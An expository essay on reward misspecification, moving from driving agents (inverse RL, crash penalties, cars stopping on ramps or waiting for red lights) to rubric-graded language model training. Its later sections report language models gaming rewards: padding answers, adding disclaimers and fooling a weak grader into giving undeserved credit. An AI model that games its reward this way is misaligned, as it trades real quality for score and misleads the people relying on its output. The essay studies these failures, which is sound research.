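Most drivers, like the people who taught robot arms to carry coffee, can show what they want more easily than they can express it in numbers. Abbeel and Ng wrote in 2004 that they could drive competently but couldn't confidently write down a reward for driving well. So one of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and they tried to imitate the driving with a program.

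The simulated car traveled along a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all the other cars. It could move into any lane or drive off the road on either side, which was sometimes the only way to avoid a collision. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane (or side of the road) and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The table gives the share of time the driver and the program spent in each situation, for three of the styles:

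| Style | | Colliding | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | Driver | 0% | 13% | 20% | 60% | 7% |
| | Program | 0.01% | 9% | 23% | 60% | 8% |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | Driver | 12% | 6% | 47% | 47% | 0% |
| | Program | 13% | 10% | 32% | 58% | 0% |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | Driver | 6% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
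| | Program | 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last style, one feature is at its limit only because the driver put it there. In the "nice" style, the program divided its time among the lanes, even though each policy in the table maximizes a linear reward. A fast car that has to avoid collisions can't stay in one lane for long, so the corner that maximized the reward was a moderate one.

### Why matching the totals protects every named feature

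The inequality given earlier for this method holds for every set of weights of length at most 1, whatever the expert wants, so we can choose the weights. If we put a weight of 1 on collisions and 0 on everything else, the score is the collision total. The agent's collision total therefore can't differ from the expert's by more than the distance between their two lists of totals. The same argument works for every other feature, so the agent can't take any feature to an extreme unless the expert did.

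This protection doesn't extend to features missing from the list. Abbeel and Ng show that if the listed features can't fully express the expert's reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error in expressing that reward at any state.

To match the expert, the algorithm builds a collection of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. It looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, then finds the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert more than a tiny margin.

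Suppose the expert is at (5, 5) in the triangle where x + y is at most 10, and the first policy is at (10, 0). The weights that most favor the expert over this policy are proportional to −1 on x and 1 on y. Under these weights, the best policy is (0, 10). The expert is at the average of the two policies, so no weights can score it above both, and the algorithm stops.

Neither policy is close to the expert's, but choosing each half the time matches the expert's totals exactly. An agent that maximized the inferred reward would always choose (0, 10). That reward's weights correct the first policy's error and don't describe what the expert wants.

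Under this method, the agent picks a policy at random only once, at the start of a drive, so no single drive is moderate. With more features, the agent may need to mix more policies, up to the number of features plus one, which is 16 for the highway.

In the highway experiment, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds, looked at the resulting policies, and selected one for each style instead of mixing them. Their theory supports this because at least one policy in the collection does nearly as well as the expert, whatever the expert's true weights are. But someone has to find that policy, and the theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of inferred weights. Most of the weights made sense, such as a penalty for collisions in the "nice" style. In the middle-lane style, however, collisions had a small positive weight, even though the driver was supposed to be ignoring other cars.

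### Curves inside a linear reward

Later researchers asked people to compare drives instead of demonstrating them. Katz and colleagues used the Driver scene, in which another car moves from the right lane to the middle one. Their linear reward had four hand-written features:

| Purpose | Feature |
| --- | --- |
| Staying in a lane | e^(−d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane center |
| Keeping speed | −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed |
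| Heading | sin θ, where θ is 90° when the car points straight down the road |
| Avoiding collisions | −e^(−(7a² + 3b²)), where a and b are the sideways and lengthwise distances to the other car |

(The published lane formula has no minus sign, which would reward the car for leaving its lane. The table adds one, since the researchers say that higher values of every feature are better.)

All four features are nonlinear. The lane, speed and heading features each peak at a value the designers chose, and the collision penalty shrinks as the cars move apart. A car that optimizes all four features therefore drives straight, at the target speed, in the center of a lane, and well clear of the other car, as the designers want.

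The curve avoids the problem of a straight line that fits ordinary speeds but keeps rising beyond them. The target speed of 1 is also the car's maximum, but the curve still matters because slowing to 0.9 lowers the reward by only 0.01. Other features can easily outweigh that loss and lead the agent to slow down a little.

The collision feature shows how much the shape matters. Suppose that our car is directly behind another one, and that each unit of distance between them costs c points because our car arrives later. With a weight of 1 on the collision feature, the best gap b is the one that maximizes

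−e^(−3b²) − c × b

The table compares this with a reward that gives 1 point for each unit of distance:

| Cost per unit of gap | Best gap with the collision feature | Best gap with plain distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.19 | as large as possible |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | as large as possible |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | as large as possible |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

With plain distance, the car either falls back as far as it can or closes the gap completely. With the curved feature, it keeps a sensible gap over a wide range of costs. The last row is an exception because the penalty levels off when the cars are very close, so closing the rest of the gap adds little to it.

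The best gap also depends on the number 3 in the formula. If the designers had written 12 instead, the best gap at a cost of 0.2 would be 0.60 instead of 1.08. Quadrupling the cost from 0.1 to 0.4 changes the gap by less than that. Preference learning estimates the weights, but the designers have to choose constants like this one by hand.

### Fifteen drivers, nearly one drive

Katz and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers to compare 100 pairs of drives each, and then another 75 pairs to test the learned rewards. With the four hand-written features, the best drive under each person's learned reward was almost identical for 14 of the 15 people. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had also found that their participants had similar reward functions and almost indistinguishable drives.

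One explanation is that most people want the same kind of driving. Another is that the features peak in the same places for everyone, so different weights make little difference. The study gives some support to the second explanation. When the researchers added a fifth feature, which a neural network learned from each person's choices, the reward predicted the choices of 14 people 2% to 21% better. The best drives also began to differ from person to person.

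The hand-written collision feature squares the distance between the cars, so it has the same value whether the car is ahead or behind. Once the network had the information to tell these positions apart, one user's learned feature was higher in front of the other car. The original reward lacked that preference, but nobody has shown that this made the drives worse, and the participants didn't rate the final drives.

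The person whose drive stood out had often chosen clips of a car moving backward, and the reward learned from those choices produced a drive that began in reverse. The reversing came from these odd choices, not from the reward's linearity or a missing feature.

The questions did include extreme behavior. When the program chose pairs of drives only for how much it could learn from the answer, it could offer someone a choice between a car that repeatedly crashed into its neighbor and one that left the road and backed up. As in mini-golf, extreme options were the most informative. Katz and colleagues instead generated each drive by maximizing a plausible reward, which made the options more realistic.

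### Driving and being driven

A 2017 driving study by Chandrayee Basu and colleagues, which Bıyık and colleagues cite, suggests that people want a car to drive more timidly than they do. Learning from demonstrations assumes that people want the car to drive as they do.

Suppose someone follows other cars at 20 meters but would prefer 30 meters as a passenger. An agent that matches their feature totals will stay about 20 meters behind, and more demonstrations will only increase its confidence in that distance. A method that infers weights will put too little weight on distance. The guarantee still holds, but it applies to the reward that explains the person's driving, not the one they want the car to maximize.

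The car in this example has no feature at an extreme, and distance is one of the listed features, so the problem is in the evidence. Part of the reason may be that drivers know when they are about to brake. Knox and colleagues point out that passengers can be frightened when a driver brakes later than they would like, because they briefly don't know whether the driver has noticed the danger. Asking people to compare clips of drives lets them judge as passengers, though watching a clip is different from sitting in the car.

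### Crashing halfway

When designers choose the weights themselves, they can make cruder mistakes. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. They compared the score for leaving the car parked with the score for driving successfully halfway to the destination and then crashing. Almost anyone would rather leave the car parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the comparison, and in seven of those the trip that ended in a crash scored higher.

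A weighted sum can easily rank a crash above staying parked. Suppose a trip is one kilometer long, each meter of progress earns 1 point, and a crash subtracts 100. A car that crashes halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400 points, while a car that stays parked scores 0.

A penalty of 600 would put the two in the right order but would still be far too low. At 1 point per meter, a car that crashed every 600 meters would earn 600 points between crashes and lose 600 at each one, so it would score the same as a parked car. Driving breaks even with staying parked when the number of meters between crashes equals the penalty. A designer who wants at least 100,000 kilometers between crashes therefore needs a penalty of 100 million points.

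Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for all nine rewards and compared it with American crash statistics. None of the rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest would have favored driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is also a rough estimate, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 to change the result.

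These rewards make a bad tradeoff between two named features. The trained cars may still have driven well, because a car that can finish the trip earns more by finishing than by crashing. The low crash penalty matters when the car can't drive safely, for example in a snowstorm, when a sensible person would stay home.

Designers have reason to keep the crash penalty low at first, because an untrained agent crashes constantly and a huge penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves, until it reaches the value people actually want.

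They also suggest measuring everything in money, so that the weights don't have to come from trial and error. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometer of travel were worth a dollar, one death would cancel out 11.6 million kilometers. It is harder to put a price on a passenger's fear or breaking the law.

Even progress is hard to score. One taxi service might always drop you halfway to your destination, while another takes you all the way on half of your trips and cancels the rest. If each meter earns the same reward, both get the same average score, but Knox and colleagues say they would prefer the one that cancels. Raising the weight on progress wouldn't help, because it would raise both scores equally.

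### Rewarding good habits

At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the lane center, steering straight or not changing lanes. But good drivers sometimes depart from these habits. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

Maximilian Jaritz and colleagues trained a racing agent with a reward that encouraged it to stay in the center of the track. The agent pushed this rewarded feature to its limit, always trying to stay in the center even where a different line would have been better. This made it drive worse, though not disastrously.

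Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that designers had already found the worst ones by watching their agents, then adjusted the rewards to remove them. If so, the published results look safer than the method that produced them. In 2024, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* still found that driving researchers paid too little attention to reward design. It also noted that the right reward depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

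### When a bigger network finds a better trick

A reward can also look fine until a more capable agent maximizes it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by training neural networks of different sizes on deliberately flawed rewards. In their traffic simulations, the agent controlled a few of the cars, and the true goal was to keep both commute times and accelerations low. They tried four proxies:

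| Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? |
| --- | --- |
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes |

The top two proxies have the right features but the wrong weights. Only one of them did harm, which is consistent with the geometry because optimizing the wrong weights can still lead to a good corner.

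The third proxy is an early version of the on-ramp problem described earlier. Smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 18 m/s. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 20 m/s, and the average speed rises to 400/21, or about 19 m/s, so stopping earns a higher reward. The passenger in the stopped car never arrives, but this affects the proxy only through one speed of zero among 21. The agent therefore improves a feature the proxy rewards by worsening one it leaves out.

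In all three harmful cases, the proxy reward suddenly rose and the true reward fell once the networks reached a certain size. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning.

In another test, the researchers let the agent control acceleration more precisely. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. The agent seems to have gained nothing from the harm, so it looks more like the agent drifted into worse behavior than sacrificed true reward for proxy reward.

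Pan and colleagues also studied environments based on a pandemic, a video game and insulin treatment. Across all their environments, the true reward fell for five of nine proxies. They designed the proxies to be flawed, so this is weak evidence of how often an ordinary designer's reward would fail. They also caution that a larger network isn't always more capable, although longer training and better information had similar effects in some of the other environments.

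### Waiting at a green light

Summed rewards can also make training go wrong. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) studied a popular reward from Roach, an earlier driving agent. The reward adds up points at each moment for having the right speed, position and heading, as defined by hand-written rules.

At a red light, the right speed is zero, so a stopped car earns full points for speed as long as the light stays red. Traffic lights in the CARLA simulator are red for long periods and green for short ones. Some agents learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one, because waiting earned points with no risk of a collision.

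Many agents eventually did this less, but they didn't stop completely. One fully trained agent was traveling at 4 m/s, slowed to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, and accelerated to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues think it was trying to catch the next red light. While the car waited, it matched the rules as closely as possible but made no progress toward its destination. The Roach reward encourages progress only indirectly.

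The researchers proposed a reward based on a single feature, the percentage of the route that the car completes in each time step:

reward = route completed × penalty factors − T

Each penalty factor is 1 if the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it doesn't. A collision or running a red light ends the drive and subtracts T = 1 point, compared with 100 points for completing the whole route.

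Because this formula multiplies its terms, a parked car that completes none of the route scores zero, however well it does on the other terms. If the terms were added, the car could collect points for perfect position and heading forever. The total is also capped at 100, so a car can't accumulate points without limit while waiting at a traffic light.

The researchers trained agents on both rewards with two sizes of *mini-batch*, the set of experiences a learning algorithm uses for each update. The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across five training runs:

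| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of terms (Roach) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batches, agents trained on the sum got stuck. On many routes they didn't drive, which kept their position and heading perfect but lost points on speed. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer.

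Parking was a *local optimum* under the Roach reward, meaning that every small change lowered the score, even though a bigger change would have raised it. The result resembles the corner effect, with two features at their limits and a third sacrificed, but the cause is different. The researchers suggest that larger mini-batches reduce the random variation that might otherwise move an agent out of a local optimum.

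If each reward gets the mini-batch size that suits it, the simple one leads by only 4 points, a small lead compared with the variation between runs. Its main advantage is that it works with large mini-batches, which make it practical to train on much more data. With 300 million samples instead of 10 million, and mini-batches of 16,384, the agent (also called CaRL) scored 64. Roach with its original settings scored 22, but the extra data and other changes account for much of that gap. A planner based on hand-written rules scored 73, but it used information about each scenario that the other planners didn't have.

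The simple reward would still fail the test Knox and colleagues proposed, because crashing halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and staying parked earns none. Yet the CaRL agent had only about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles as Roach. A crash loses the agent 1 point and also forfeits the rest of the route, so an agent that can finish has a strong reason not to crash. An agent has much less reason to refuse a trip it can't finish safely.

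### What the driving scores leave out

Comfort is the feature most likely to get worse in these experiments. Jaeger and colleagues penalized uncomfortable driving, but they set wide limits because they had no data on what people find comfortable in CARLA's cars. They warn that the resulting driving might not be comfortable in a real car.

The driving score does not measure comfort. At one stage, the researchers changed how the agent picks its actions to make full throttle and full brake less likely. The average driving score was 41 both before and after. The change may have made the ride much smoother, but the score would not show it.

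Leaving progress out of the reward can be just as serious. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier reward that penalized only collisions and leaving the road. Under that reward, the best policy is to stay parked if the other cars react to the agent. The agent still learned to drive, partly because it also imitated human drivers and partly because the other cars replayed recorded movements and would crash into it if it stood still.

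Composite driving scores are meant to cover more of what matters. The nuPlan benchmark scores driving in 15-second scenes based on real traffic, using a weighted average of progress, safe timing, speed-limit compliance and comfort. A serious violation such as a collision reduces the whole score to zero, so a car can't make up for a crash with extra progress.

A version of CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 on nuPlan when other cars replayed recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to it. Its training reward was still mainly route completion, so a car that finished its route before the 15-second scenario ended could gain no more reward and had no incentive to avoid a crash. The researchers fixed this by adding a small bonus for every moment without a serious infraction.

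A car can still get a high average score while neglecting one feature. If comfort made up a tenth of the score, a car with 10 out of 100 for comfort and full marks for everything else would score 91. Nothing suggests that CaRL drove like that, but we can't rule it out from the overall score alone.

Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead. Replaying the drivers' recorded routes scored 93.5 against recorded traffic but only 80.3, well below CaRL, when the other cars reacted. The score fell because a replayed route can't adjust when the surrounding cars behave differently than they did in the recording.

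As Jaeger and colleagues describe it, another system, GIGAFLOW, trains an agent on many random combinations of reward weights, and the agent learns to drive according to whichever combination it is given. The designer tunes the weights after training, and so can try different tradeoffs without retraining the agent, but only among features already in the reward. GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, close to the 93.1 of the best version of CaRL, but used about 1,000 times as many samples.

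## Does the same thing happen to language models scored on named criteria?

A driving score starts from quantities such as distance and speed, but the quality of a written answer has no obvious unit. Researchers who train language models therefore often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer with a weight for each. A second language model, the *grader*, checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the results.

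Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula:

reward = (w1·c1 + w2·c2 + ... + wk·ck) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wk)

Each c is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise, so the reward is between 0 and 1. A language model wrote a separate rubric for every training question and labeled each criterion by importance. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria about avoiding a common pitfall 0.9.

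One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. With those weights, its rubric is roughly this:

| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Uses the right formula for the amount of bicarbonate | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first treatment is only a partial correction | 0.7 |
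| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 |
| Doesn't omit the risks of correcting the acidity too fast | 0.9 |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 0.3 |

The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets the first five criteria scores 4.1/5.3, or 0.77. A sentence about the risks raises this to 0.94, and a remark about the base deficit raises it to 1. Three more paragraphs about other treatments would leave the score at 1, even if they were irrelevant or wrong.

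### What the geometry predicts

Over many answers, each feature is a pass rate between 0% and 100%. If a model can meet all the criteria at once, the best corner has every pass rate at 100% for any positive weights. If two criteria compete, as completeness and brevity often do, the model should favor the one that adds more to its score. Qualities without a criterion are like the features missing from a subset proxy, so the model should give them up wherever that raises its score.

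The bicarbonate rubric has no criterion for length, and each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. So we expect training to produce long answers that cover many points.

### Fourteen features without training

An early version of this kind of reward held up well under optimization. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate answers from 1 to 10 on 13 named features, including helpfulness, factuality and readability. They added length as a fourteenth feature and fitted the weights to people's choices between pairs of answers.

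With GPT-3.5 as the rater, the largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail, 0.187 for factuality and 0.184 for readability. Length had a weight of 0.101, while not being too long had only 0.016. (These weights are comparable because the researchers had rescaled all the features to have the same spread.)

The researchers used best-of-N selection, with up to 256 answers per question, instead of training a model on this reward. As N increased, the selected answers became more detailed and more responsive to the user's context, but readability improved less. Most of the features were positively correlated, so selecting for one tended to increase others too.

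They also compared the weighted sum with an ordinary reward model, using a third model's scores as the true reward. As N increased, the weighted sum's average score and the true reward nearly always rose together, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 1.00. For the ordinary reward model, the correlations were 0.67 on one dataset and 0.06 on the other. The researchers suggest that the weighted sum was less sensitive to quirks in the data because it had only 14 weights to fit.

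However, the original model here was small, and best-of-N can select only from answers the model already gives. Training can produce answers that the original model would almost never give.

### What rubric training improves

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers per question, and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring ones more likely. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, the best version scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on a single overall rating. It also did up to 7% better on a multiple-choice science test, where including more material can't earn points.

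In the best version, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of a weighted sum of the criteria. The weighted sum also improved on the untrained model, but the researchers warn that fixed weights can be brittle.

Using the same four equally weighted criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) for every question did worse than using rubrics written for each question. In another test, removing the importance labels or the pitfall criteria made little difference. Gunjal and colleagues think useful pitfall criteria are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate the model's mistakes.

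### More complete and less accurate

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) looked for qualities that got worse. They trained a similar model for five passes over about 12,500 medical questions. The grader was fairly reliable, and its judgments matched the majority of three stronger models on 92% of criteria.

Those three models then compared answers from before and after training. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers about 86% of the time. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers about 78% of the time. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

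| Quality | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. According to the three models, the trained model met more of the criteria for including things (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those for avoiding things (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer. The model met 60% of those criteria, up from 26%.

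This is close to what the geometry predicts, except that the criteria didn't reach their ceiling. One reason may be that the model doesn't see the rubric when it answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the untrained model the medical rubrics, it scored 0.75, more than training achieved without them. A model that has to guess the criteria can do well by mentioning everything the rubric might include.

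Suppose each extra claim has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion worth 0.1 and a 10% chance of being false. If false claims are not penalized, each extra claim adds 0.02 to the reward on average, so training favors adding more. With a penalty of 0.3 for each false claim, an extra claim would lower the reward by 0.01 on average, and training would favor leaving it out.

The fall in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than less reliable claims. For the same question, answers that met more of the criteria for including things also contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false stayed about the same. The rating scale counts errors (one or two earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3), so a longer answer can get a lower rating just because it makes more claims. The extra errors still matter to a patient who reads the whole answer.

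The comparison without a rubric wasn't entirely neutral either, because its judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The judges were language models, and the researchers trained only one model in each setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

Training on named criteria doesn't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on about 320 instruction-following prompts, each with an average of about seven expert-written criteria, raised the rubric score on held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. The average answer became a third shorter, from 1,097 to 733 tokens (words or parts of words). These prompts asked for different things than the medical questions did. The experiment was also small, with only 81 held-out prompts, and the researchers had used those same prompts to choose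 the best version of the model.

### A high score from a fooled grader

A language model that gets full marks for explaining a risk may only have convinced the grader that it did so, whereas a robot that maximizes speed does go fast.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their training with a less accurate grader, GPT-4o-mini. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met that all three stronger models rejected. Over training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. About a third of the mistakes involved giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

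Grader error can cause the problem by itself. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader known biases, and models trained with it learned to exploit them.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters for 600 steps, again with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Late in training, the largest model earned about 98% of the available reward on medical questions and 95% on science questions.

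Every 20 steps, a stronger grader also scored the model's answers on separate benchmarks. On the medical benchmark, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and later averaged 28%, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave on the same benchmark rose to 72%. On the science benchmark, the stronger grader's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A grader that is always too generous by the same amount couldn't produce this pattern, because its scores would rise and fall with the stronger grader's.

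The 98% score is therefore extreme, but the responses may not show the rubric's qualities to an extreme degree. The later decline could be due to the grader giving undeserved credit during training, to the training rubrics leaving out qualities that the benchmarks' own rubrics measured, or to both.

Mahmoud and colleagues used two graders. With the better one, overall quality fell by about 1 point instead of 2.3 in medicine, and by about 0.3 instead of 1.7 in science. This suggests that grader error caused much of the damage. The rest is consistent with an incomplete rubric, because even the three stronger models rated the trained model's answers higher when they applied the rubric. But the better grader still made some mistakes, and the researchers didn't test changing the rubric's weights or adding penalties, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the remaining damage comes from each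 cause.

### Caps and the pull of the starting model

A rubric score also has a cap. Once an answer meets a criterion, more of the same doesn't raise the score, whereas a car rewarded linearly for speed always scores higher by going faster. A criterion can even reward moderation, as in Go and colleagues' list, where answers that were "not too long" got the top score for length. Such a feature works like the curved speed feature in the driving studies, so maximizing it does no harm if the grader judges it well. The problem comes from quantities that underlie the criteria, such as the number of claims, which have no cap.

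Training usually includes a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, which also weakens the analogy. In its textbook form, the agent maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence

and the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This policy isn't at a corner, because every answer the starting model might give keeps some probability. But a small β leaves the penalty with little influence. Mahmoud and colleagues used 0.01. With that value, if one answer scores 0.1 more than another, the formula makes it about 22,000 times as likely relative to the other as it was before training. With a β of 0.1, it would be only 2.7 times as likely.

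Their algorithm rescales the rewards and stops before reaching the best policy, so these numbers are only a guide. All four of their main runs used the same penalty, so the results can't show how much it held the model back. (At least the reward can't have a heavy tail, the case in which such a penalty may fail completely, because it never exceeds 1.)

### Changing the sum

Some researchers have replaced the plain sum. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) started with a weighted sum but found that, early in training, a model could quickly learn to exploit particular criteria without improving. They studied answers with suspiciously high scores and wrote a new rubric to detect these exploits.

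Failing a critical criterion like this can cancel the whole reward, as a collision does in the nuPlan driving score. The researchers also gave less extra reward for improving on a criterion where the score was already high, which favors balance as √x + √y does.

Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on just over 5,000 examples, using more than 10,000 rubrics. Its average score on seven benchmarks, mostly for writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions, rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but one instruction-following score fell from 83.6 to 81.7. Training on strict instructions and creative tasks together had often lowered overall performance, so the researchers trained on them in separate stages.

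Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that answers that meet different criteria can earn the same total. They treat the results on each criterion as evidence about one underlying quality, much as an exam board might give more weight to questions that distinguish strong students from weak ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training.

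Yang and colleagues keep the sum but ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. On average, this reduces every weight in about the same proportion, which doesn't change which answer is best. The researchers think it may help because the model can't rely as easily on a trick that satisfies one criterion. In the science experiment, ignoring about half of the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.
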